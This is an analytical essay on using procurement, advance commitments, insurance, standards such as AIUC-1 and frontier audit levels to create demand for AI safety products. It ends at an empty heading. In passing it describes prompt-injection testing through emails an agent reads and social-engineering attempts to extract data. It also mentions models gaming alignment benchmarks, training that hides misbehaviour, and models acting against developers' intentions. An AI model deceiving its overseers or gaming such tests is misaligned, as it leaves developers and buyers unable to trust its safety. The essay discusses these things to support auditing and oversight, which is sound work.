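# Using procurement, advance-purchase commitments and insurance to create markets for AI safety products

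## AI safety products and why too few are bought

AI safety products are goods and services that make an AI system less dangerous, protect it from theft or attack, or let outsiders check what its maker claims about it. Examples include a consultancy's tests of whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen, and tamper-proof cases for the chips in a data centre. Some customers are frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many more are deployers, which use or resell systems built on someone else's model.

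Economists commonly worry that buyers acting in their own interest may buy less of goods like these than would be best for society. Governments can respond with regulation or research grants. They can also try to create demand by buying products themselves, committing to buy products that don't exist yet, and using insurance.

### What is on sale

*Assuring growth*, a briefing by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) for the British think tank Social Market Foundation, divides the field into alignment, security, auditing, risk management and digital authentication. The table leaves out authentication, which covers watermarks and identity tags for AI-generated content and AI agents. The briefing mentions all four suppliers in the table but names customers only for Gryphon Scientific. For the other three, the table lists typical buyers.

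| Group | What a buyer gets | A supplier | A typical buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability tools | Methods for keeping a model to its developer's intentions, or for seeing how it reaches its outputs | Aligned AI | A frontier developer |
| Security for models and data centres | Attack testing, firewalls for a model's inputs and outputs, encryption of model weights, chip enclosures | Mindgard | A bank with a customer chatbot |
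| Audit and evaluation services | Tests for dangerous capabilities, bias audits, inspections | Gryphon Scientific (now part of Deloitte) | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Monitoring and risk-management software | Records of what a system does, compliance paperwork, incident response | Holistic AI | An employer that screens job applicants with AI |

A company can license monitoring software today, but most of the alignment tools and some of the security products still needed a good deal of research when Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wrote. Those security products include ways to train a model without ever decrypting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

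### How much buyers spend

The best recent figures cover software. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, put worldwide spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026, up 83% from 2025, and forecast $4.8 billion for 2027 and almost $7.7 billion for 2028. Of the 2026 total, $508 million goes on application security, $433 million on controlling how people use AI, $275 million on governance platforms and $251 million on gateways, which sit between a company and the models it uses; nearly half is listed as "other". The figures probably exclude human audits and data-centre hardware.

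Gartner (2026) estimated in May that total AI spending in 2026 comes to about $2.6 trillion, so buyers spend roughly 11 cents on securing AI for every $100 they spend on AI. Most of the $2.6 trillion goes to chips, buildings and services, and spending on securing AI equals nearly 9% of the $33 billion that customers pay for models alone. The May estimate also includes $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity", but most of that must be for something other than securing AI, presumably security software that uses AI.

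Estimates of market size depend heavily on definitions. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put the AI governance market at $492 million in 2026 and just over $1 billion by 2030. An older forecast, Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030*, put governance software at $15.8 billion in 2030. The two firms are almost certainly counting different things. Dell'Oro expects "AI systems security" to grow from virtually nothing to nearly $8 billion by 2030, with almost 60 vendors already competing, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*.

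The most quoted forecast, made in 2024 by the San Francisco investment firm Juniper Ventures, now looks far too high. Juniper projected that the market for AI assurance technology would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which means more than doubling every year for seven years. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways repeated the figure without setting out the model behind it, then multiplied it by 8.5%, Britain's share of the cybersecurity market, to get almost $24 billion of possible British revenue. Juniper had an interest in a high forecast. DNV, a certification company that put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund, describes the firm as investing exclusively in AI assurance. On the projected path, the market would have reached about $14.5 billion by 2026. Gartner's $2.8 billion covers a narrower market, but even a generous allowance for that does not close the gap. Spending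 would have to grow 36-fold in two years to get from Gartner's figure for 2028 to Juniper's for 2030.

According to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance and added £1.01 billion of value to the economy. (Assurance means testing, auditing or certification that gives others grounds to trust a claim about an AI system.) The study extended the previous five years' growth to project £6.53 billion by 2035, a rise of about 18% a year. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the projection to £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption fall. Both projections start from the same £1.01 billion estimate, so neither has yet been checked against a newer measurement.

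### Why demand falls short

DSIT estimated that British customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion a year more on AI assurance than they did. The range is so wide that the size of the shortfall is close to guesswork, but its causes are better understood. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by Frontier Economics, the consultancy behind DSIT's numbers, lists information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failures. For some products, a shortage of independent customers is also a cause.

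Developers buy too few safety products partly because some of the harm these products prevent would fall on other people. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a security upgrade that removes a one-in-fifty chance that thieves steal its model weights. A theft would cost the developer $100 million in lost business and cost the victims of the thieves' later cyberattacks $2 billion. The upgrade is worth $42 million to everyone together but only $2 million to the developer, so a developer that counts only its own losses would turn it down.

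Kraprayoon (2025) argues in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that companies fix the failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service. They are likelier to neglect the study of unexpected capabilities, which is expensive and earns little in the short term, and defences against state-backed thieves, which take years to develop and have no clear demand. Failures that arise when many AI agents interact may go unmanaged because nobody can say who is liable. Demand for safety also depends on who the customer is. Governments and large companies tend to be cautious buyers, as the Washington think tank CNAS points out in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), while consumers know less about the risks and may pass them on to others. When a developer uses a powerful model only internally, no outside customer can demand safeguards.

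Buyers also struggle to tell good safety work from bad. One auditor might spend three months on a system and charge £200,000, while another runs a checklist for £20,000. Both issue certificates, and a customer who cannot see the difference chooses the cheaper one. Eventually the careful auditor does less thorough work or closes. The British evidence is fairly consistent with this, though it does not prove that good firms are leaving. The UK government conceded in its roadmap that the quality of products on the market is unclear. The roadmap and DSIT both cite a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could cause harm. In DSIT's survey of British business leaders, 98% knew of risk assessments but only 35% knew of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Sellers lack information as well,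 because an outside auditor needs access to a model and its developer may refuse it.

Copying also discourages investment in AI safety products. Suppose a start-up spends $5 million discovering a training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users. Once the idea gets out, through a publication or a departing employee, a rival can reproduce it for a small fraction of that. The start-up can charge for little of the benefit it has created, so an investor who foresees this won't fund the work. The problem is worst for alignment research, where the product is often an idea, and matters less for a monitoring service that needs constant upkeep. Policymakers can't easily solve it with stronger secrecy, which would help the seller but defeat much of the purpose, because society wants the method to spread.

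Some products have very few possible customers. Only companies that train frontier models need protection for frontier weights. Say a supplier spends $20 million developing a secure chip enclosure that then costs $1,000 a unit to make, and four developers could use it. Once the $20 million is spent, each developer knows that the supplier will accept any price above $1,000. Economists call this hold-up, and a supplier who foresees it won't develop the enclosure. Developers can also do the work themselves, and they know their own models best. DSIT found that AI developers were both key customers for assurance and its largest group of suppliers, making up 225 of the 524 firms, compared with 84 specialists. In-house work may well be good, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust the result. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from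 a profit-motivated developer.

### What competition does unaided

In a recent game-theoretic model, competition has mixed effects on safety investment, rather than simply leading companies to skimp on safety to undercut each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and at least two competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use the model in a customer chatbot. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and sets its volume of business. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, only the agency suffers the reputational damage or penalties.

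An agency's cost per unit of business is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency collects and n the amount the provider collects. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it fits the agency's work less closely. The cost of accidents that training could prevent is b, the speed at which extra data prevents them is β, and a is what remains with a perfectly trained model. It pays each agency to top up the provider's training until the total in brackets reaches a target

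T = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of data and A measures how strongly the agency's profit responds to its own costs.

Competition works through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it expands and takes customers from its rivals. Because it ignores what its rivals lose, it invests more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. With five agencies whose services are halfway to being perfect substitutes, and β set at 1, Tsoy's formulas give a target about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit, but about 3% below the level that maximises profits and customers' gains from trade together. With closer substitutes, the target exceeds the second level too.

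More competitors do not necessarily bring more safety, because as agencies enter the market, each one earns less profit and lowers its safety target. The provider's incentive to invest in safety grows with the number of agencies, since one round of training serves every customer. With enough customers, the provider may do all the safety work itself.

The provider can still do too little safety work, because it recovers only part of what that work is worth to the agencies. If the agencies still top up, ρ is one half and the provider captures half the gain through a subscription fee, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit. The agencies would together pay for more, but each negotiates only its own fee. The chatbots end up just as safe in this case, but the industry overpays because five agencies separately buy what one provider could have supplied to all. If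 the agencies have stopped topping up, the provider's underinvestment makes the models less safe.

Minimum safety standards never lower total investment in this model, although very strict ones can drive the provider or the agencies out of the market. Shifting existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fee to match. A subsidy for the provider's safety work could help with the bargaining problem.

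So competitive pressure acts on deployers and reaches the developer only through fees. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the deployer bears the financial losses from accidents, which excludes most of the harm to outsiders described above. The result best explains why companies buy software that prevents their chatbots from causing problems, which is roughly what Gartner counts. It gives little reason to expect similar spending on the security of model weights or research on dangerous capabilities.

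### Paying for effort and paying for results

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) examines whether markets can do more than this. It argues that companies already treat AI risk as business risk and hold back from using AI because they cannot measure that risk. It writes the value of an AI project to a company as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the uncertainty of the return, and λ is the company's dislike of uncertainty (unrelated to Tsoy's λ). For example, if λ is 0.5, a project with an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $8 million is worth $6 million to the company. An audit or an insurance policy that cuts the standard deviation to $2 million raises this to $9 million, so the company should pay up to $3 million for it.

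On this view, insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence can all make safety profitable, and they are self-enforcing because a company that ignores them loses money. The argument is persuasive for risks that the company bears. But E(X) is a private return, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues note, so it leaves out harm to others unless something makes the company bear the cost of that harm. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

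Public money can support AI safety products through push funding, which pays for effort whether or not a product results, or through demand pull, which pays for purchases or results. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced an example of push funding in July 2025, the Alignment Project, which has more than £15 million behind it and gives researchers grants of up to £1 million. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed £50 million of demand pull for Britain, including a £10 million prize for techniques that let a developer prove facts about a model without revealing private data. A prize shifts the risk of failure from the funder to the inventor, who also needs money to live and work on until it is awarded. Demand pull also requires the funder to describe success in advance. This is feasible for a secure computing cluster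 but very hard for "understanding what a model is thinking", so basic alignment research will probably continue to depend on grants.

Purchasing is the simplest pull mechanism. A government that buys AI systems can require every seller to supply evidence of safety, such as the results of an independent security test. Each bidder then has to hire a tester, which brings testers new customers. If the seller offers the same model to everyone, private customers benefit too. This approach affects only companies that want the contract, and it works best for safety products that already exist.

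In an advance market commitment, a sponsor commits to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist from any supplier that meets a published specification. For instance, it might commit $100 million for chip enclosures that survive a stated list of attacks without slowing the chips. Suppliers invest at their own risk, and if none succeeds the sponsor pays nothing. Because the sponsor fixes the price or subsidy beforehand, a few powerful customers have less room to push the supplier's price down afterwards. In an advance purchase agreement, the sponsor makes a similar promise to one named supplier.

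Insurers can create demand for safety products they don't need themselves. An insurer that covers a deployer's losses wants those losses to be small, so it can charge less to a customer with good monitoring software or refuse to cover one without it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to commercial property in the United States, where owners facing steep premiums put on new roofs to get better terms. A roof, however, protects the owner's own building. Insurance creates demand for products that prevent harm to third parties only where the policyholder would be legally liable for that harm, because otherwise the premium doesn't reflect it.

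## Standards, tests and audits that define what is bought

A government that promises to pay for a secure chip enclosure has to define what counts as secure. An insurer that charges less for good monitoring has to define good monitoring, and a law that requires developers to buy audits has to specify what an audit involves. Someone other than the seller must also be able to check whether the product meets the definition. Otherwise, buyers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

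### From a claim to a purchase

Suppose an airline wants to buy an AI agent to carry out tasks such as looking up bookings and issuing refunds. The seller claims that the agent does not leak customer data. The seller could seek certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to support this claim. The start-up AIUC runs the standard and also uses it in arranging insurance.

The claim must first become a requirement. AIUC-1's data and privacy rules cover leaks of personal information and login details, and the exposure of one customer's data to another, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. The tester must still decide what counts as a leak. For example, an agent that confirms to a stranger that a named passenger is on tomorrow's flight has arguably leaked personal information, even if it never displayed a booking.

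A tester could then fill a copy of the booking system with invented passengers and try to extract their details, perhaps by posing as a passenger's husband or by hiding instructions in an email that the agent will read. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman discuss a process with thousands of simulated attacks. UiPath, which sells automation software, announced that its certification had involved more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to the wiki page *AIUC-1*.

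An auditor chosen by the seller also examines the company's safeguards around the agent. For the airline's agent, the auditor might check that its database account can open only the logged-in customer's record, and that staff review the logs. The certification company BSI sells these audits, as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes. A seller that passes gets a certificate that lasts a year, with outside tests repeated every quarter.

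The airline's security team can then rely on the certificate instead of staging its own attacks. Fin, whose customer-service agent holds the certificate, recommends it to buyers for roughly this purpose on its page *AIUC-1 Certification*. The standard also benefits companies that sell testing tools. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a sales page for one such tool, advertises 209 security tests and a paid "readiness assessment", and warns sellers that procurement teams will ask about the standard.

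The airline has bought evidence for a narrower claim than the seller's. According to Fini, another agent vendor, testers score an agent's behaviour by its pass rate over a fixed set of attempts, so a certificate depends on a cut-off. If the cut-off were 99.5%, an agent could leak data in 10 of 2,000 attempts and still pass.

An agent with a perfect score may still leak. If it leaks in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of n attempts without a leak is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, so 2,000 clean attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only leak rates above about 0.15%. At that rate, an agent that handles 500,000 conversations a month would leak in 750 of them. This calculation assumes that the attempts resemble real conversations. The true figure is probably lower because most customers are not attackers, but the airline learns little from the test about attacks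 the testers didn't think of.

### Specifying the company, the product or the audit

While AIUC-1 sets requirements for a product, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how a company manages AI. To be certified, a company has to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, assign responsibility to named people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An accredited certification body then checks that it does these things.

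An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show the airline that the seller had thought about data leaks and had a procedure for dealing with them, but not how often the agent leaks. The standard sets no maximum, so a conscientious company could hold the certificate while selling a fairly leaky agent. The certificate's advantage is that it can remain meaningful through several changes of model, because the management process can stay the same.

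AIUC-1 is more specific, with 51 requirements divided into 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a reseller's listing. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Operational controls undergo an annual review, and technical testing takes place at least quarterly. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, describes these testable requirements as the standard's main advantage over frameworks and statements of principle.

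AIUC-1 has two weaknesses. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which of its systems to submit and how much of the surrounding software to include. A buyer such as an airline should therefore check that the certificate covers the version it is buying, with the same tools and data access. AIUC also accredits its own auditors, whereas outside accreditation bodies supervise the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

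Neither standard was written for the companies that train frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of those companies. The levels specify how much the auditor sees, for how long, and how far outsiders can rely on the conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
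|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing through the model's software interface, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with a partial view of the models' internals, safety documents, sample logs and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud; problems in systems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
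| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools or the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

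The main difference between the levels is how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements and can conclude something like "in three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

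Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be workable by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, and two work for AIUC, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits.

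The levels also address the risk that an auditor who correctly assesses one product will draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company. A developer may protect its public chatbot well while running an internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards, or leaving its model weights exposed. Those weaknesses could be acceptable to an insurer covering only the chatbot, but not to a government worried about theft of the weights.

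### Why safety is hard to specify

AI changes faster than a product like steel, whose buyers can specify a strength and expect the test to mean the same thing next year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published evaluations of OpenAI models on five dates in 2025, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An annual certificate issued that January would have been several models out of date by December. More recently, White (2026), a letter to a British parliamentary committee from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, cites METR's finding that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025.

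Changes to the surrounding software can make a test obsolete even when the model stays the same. If the airline lets its agent read email, attackers can use email to target the agent, which last quarter's tests may not have covered. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would check for smaller changes. AIUC-1's quarterly tests partly address the problem, but a seller could still change its agent the day after a test.

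A score can also improve without any fall in risk. Suppose the seller trains its agent on the 2,000 attacks in the test set, and its pass rate rises from 97% to 99.9%. The agent may have learned to protect data, or it may have learned only to recognise those attacks and still give way to the same request in another language. Tests for much more serious problems have the same uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. METR, where Cotra works, now recommends that evaluators study whether a developer's training could be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour.

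Auditors can make their tests harder to game by keeping them private and changing them often. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and run them in secure environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests. But secrecy also stops outsiders from judging whether the tests were any good.

The third difficulty is that the worst failures may be too rare to appear in testing. By the formula above, showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million conversations takes about three million conversations without a failure. According to Cotra, a wave of incidents in 2026 in which models acted against their developers' intentions led OpenAI and Anthropic to report slowing some of their training to improve safety. Both companies had long tested their models before release, so serious problems clearly got through, though nobody knows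 how many failures the tests prevented.

Giving auditors deeper access is the best response here, because an auditor who can see how a system works can assess it without waiting for it to fail. If the agent's database account cannot open another customer's record, that rules out a class of leaks more convincingly than millions of test conversations would. No comparable restriction exists for a model that might deceive its developer. Evaluators can instead test whether the developer's monitoring would catch such a model, which is somewhat easier.

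Sometimes the specification itself is too vague, even when the auditor has plenty of access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that an Anthropic report on the danger of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a bonus or an insurance payout had depended on that threshold, the parties might well have ended up in court over whether it had been crossed.

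Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of verifying companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because those claims are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outside evaluators work like scientists, devising hypotheses about the risk and publishing as much evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could challenge the reasoning, and lenient evaluators would be easier to spot.

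The argument is convincing for loss of control but much less so for data leaks, because a tester can at least count failures there. It gives sponsors another reason to fund work on loss of control through grants.

### Who asks for audits now

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, argues in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that demand for independent checks does not yet reflect their value. It says regulation, liability and market expectations drive this demand, and expects it to grow as buyers come to understand AI risks and auditors improve. Auditors also struggle to get access to systems and documents. Customer pressure might help, but Partnership on AI thinks governments may have to act directly. It does not see insurance as a ready-made solution, because insurers need much of the same testing infrastructure that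 auditors lack and mainly cover risks that create legal liability.

Expectations of certification are strongest among large companies buying AI agents. According to Resilient Cyber, the consortium behind AIUC-1 includes JP Morgan, Salesforce and Oracle. Companies of that size can make a certificate a normal condition of sale. But certification slows procurement and takes engineers' time. Fini concedes that companies using agents for low-risk internal work can reasonably skip it, and recommends it for agents that handle money, health data or regulated advice.

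Regulation has begun to create demand for audits of frontier AI developers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The delay lets audit firms recruit and train staff in 2027, knowing that some developers will have to buy audits in 2028. Firms couldn't safely do this if they had only voluntary interest to rely on.

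The law won't create a large market by itself, because few companies train frontier models. If ten of them each bought a $1 million audit every year, they would spend $10 million a year, or about 0.4% of what Gartner expects buyers to spend on securing AI in 2026. More thorough audits would raise the total, perhaps to a few tens of millions. That could support several specialist firms, but they would hardly make up an industry unless they also sold to deployers.

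METR, which conducts some of the most thorough examinations of frontier developers, accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Taking no payment frees it from one source of pressure, but its capacity depends on donors instead of growing with demand.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

Developers have also voluntarily invited in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had received employee-like access. It explained that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. The six METR staff have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic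 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and had them test GPT-5 for deception and hacking ability, among other things. In November 2026 it went further with agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

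These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though they had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, but one of the sources pointed out that evaluators can need the information a company regards as a trade secret to explain a risk. Ideas under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

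Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR had also secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know the conclusions and roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgment for the rest. This falls well short of the openness that Cotra wants, but it is better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions.

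Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted report. White refused on 4 December, saying the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that leaving it out made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons for withholding material from the public do not justify withholding it from a committee. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the public gets a redacted report and the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full one.

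Because the access is voluntary, a company can refuse it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026. Only weeks later, Anthropic gave METR desks in its offices. A law or a purchasing contract could make access compulsory and specify in advance who sees the full findings.

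### Licensing the verifiers

Even when an audit is compulsory, somebody has to decide which auditors are good enough. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes one solution. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private bodies to achieve them, and companies would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies. More recent proposals call such bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

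For the airline's agent, the government might set a target of no more than one confirmed data leak per 100,000 conversations. One IVO could apply for a licence with a plan based on simulated attacks, and another with a plan based on software that monitors live conversations. The government would approve plans that looked capable of meeting the target. The seller would hire an IVO and follow its detailed rules, and the IVO would withdraw its approval from agents that fell short. If an IVO's customers kept leaking data, the government could revoke its licence.

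Officials don't have to write technical tests that will be obsolete within months. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) can update their methods without waiting for new legislation, and they have a reason to develop better ones, because an IVO that meets the target at lower cost will win customers. This would create demand for monitoring and testing tools as well as for audits. But IVOs could also compete by being lenient, since the companies they check pay them.

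Outcome targets work best when failures are common enough to count. Suppose the customers of a good IVO face a combined 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those of a bad one face 3%. After five years, the good IVO has a 95% chance of a clean record and the bad one an 86% chance, so the government would usually learn nothing from comparing them. For catastrophic risks it would have to judge the IVOs on their methods, which brings back much of the technical work the system was supposed to avoid. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for this job, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

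Legislators appear to have made more progress with compulsory audits than with IVOs. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year. The defence would have been worth most to companies that expected to be sued, so it would have created little demand for protection against harms that courts can't trace to a developer.

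## How governments buy AI and what they require of sellers

As a customer, a government can also create demand for AI safety products by setting conditions for every AI system it buys, scoring competing bids partly on safety, buying safety products for its own use, or paying companies to develop new ones. The money goes to different suppliers in each case.

### From the budget to the supplier

Suppose a health agency has $10 million for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, and it sets conditions on the purchase. The money goes to the chatbot's seller, directly or through a reseller that keeps a share, and the seller spends some of it on meeting the conditions. If the agency asks only for a document that the seller already publishes, no safety supplier earns anything. A security tester gains a customer only if the agency wants evidence that the seller can't produce alone. FedRAMP,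 the US government's security approval for cloud services, has created business for outside assessors in this way.

The agency could instead award points for safety. Suppose it gives 60 points for quality, 10 for safety and 30 for price, with price points equal to 30 × (lowest bid ÷ bidder's price). The lowest bidder asks for $10 million and gets all 30 price points, but only 2 for safety because it has no independent test results. A rival of equal quality has a thorough outside audit and gets all 10 safety points. That 8-point lead lets the rival charge up to about $13.6 million and still tie, so an audit costing $1 million would be well worth buying. Unlike a simple condition, scoring also rewards sellers for exceeding a minimum standard.

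In a direct purchase, the agency itself pays the safety supplier. It might spend $500,000 on software that records the chatbot's conversations and flags dangerous medical advice. The supplier doesn't have to persuade the chatbot's developer to pay for scrutiny. Direct purchase creates demand for monitoring tools, evaluations and red teaming, but little demand for products that protect model weights, because an agency that rents a model usually doesn't hold its weights.

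A research and development contract pays a company to build and test something that isn't yet on sale. It helps small suppliers because the money arrives while they work. But their income stops when the contract ends unless someone buys the finished product. Britain's separate promise to buy new AI chips is meant to cover that later purchase.

### What American agencies ask for

The White House budget office, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued two AI memoranda in April 2025. Under the first, M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. These include systems that help decide who gets healthcare or public benefits. The second, M-25-22, covers buying AI and set deadlines for agencies to update their processes and contract terms (Federal News Network, *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools*, 2025). The testing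 rule is probably the best source of demand for safety products in civilian government, because an agency needs the tests even if the seller has never run any. However, agencies can do the work in-house, and officials can grant waivers.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by the budget office's director, added rules for buying large language models. The rules implement a presidential order against "woke AI" and require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers usually have the first three already, and a general email inbox can satisfy the fourth.

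An agency that wants more assurance can ask for bias test results, details of safety filters, or evidence of red teaming against biased outputs. This could bring some business to companies that sell evaluation tools. But the memo does not require an independent audit, and a developer could meet all its requirements while leaving its model weights poorly protected. The memo exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

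Vought's memo permits scoring but doesn't require it. A footnote lets agencies use sellers' disclosures to compare bids if the invitation to bid lists those disclosures as a factor. In the health agency's contest, officials would have to decide beforehand to award the 10 safety points. If they didn't, the cheaper bidder would win.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, has an AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers purchases of language models, chatbots, agents and software with a language model as a material feature, if the model handles government data. Sellers must report a material violation within 72 hours, and the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy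 for new contracts*, adds that the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend a model's use at any time.

Sellers must tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens a model's guardrails, makes its outputs more biased or less truthful, or degrades its performance. This may be the most useful provision for safety suppliers. For example, an update might make a health chatbot more willing to recommend dangerous doses of a medicine, and the seller would probably notice only if it ran the same safety tests before and after the update. The deadline therefore gives sellers a reason to buy testing software or build their own. The government also has the right to run tests, but this creates demand only when an agency pays for them.

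Brundage and colleagues want procurement rules to require audits of frontier developers, with particularly strong requirements for systems used in health and defence. They also want frontier developers that sell to governments to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. On their cost estimates, a basic audit would cost 3% to 6% of a health agency's $10 million contract. The developer could show the same audit to other agencies, so the cost per contract would soon be trivial.

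### Defence law and European model clauses

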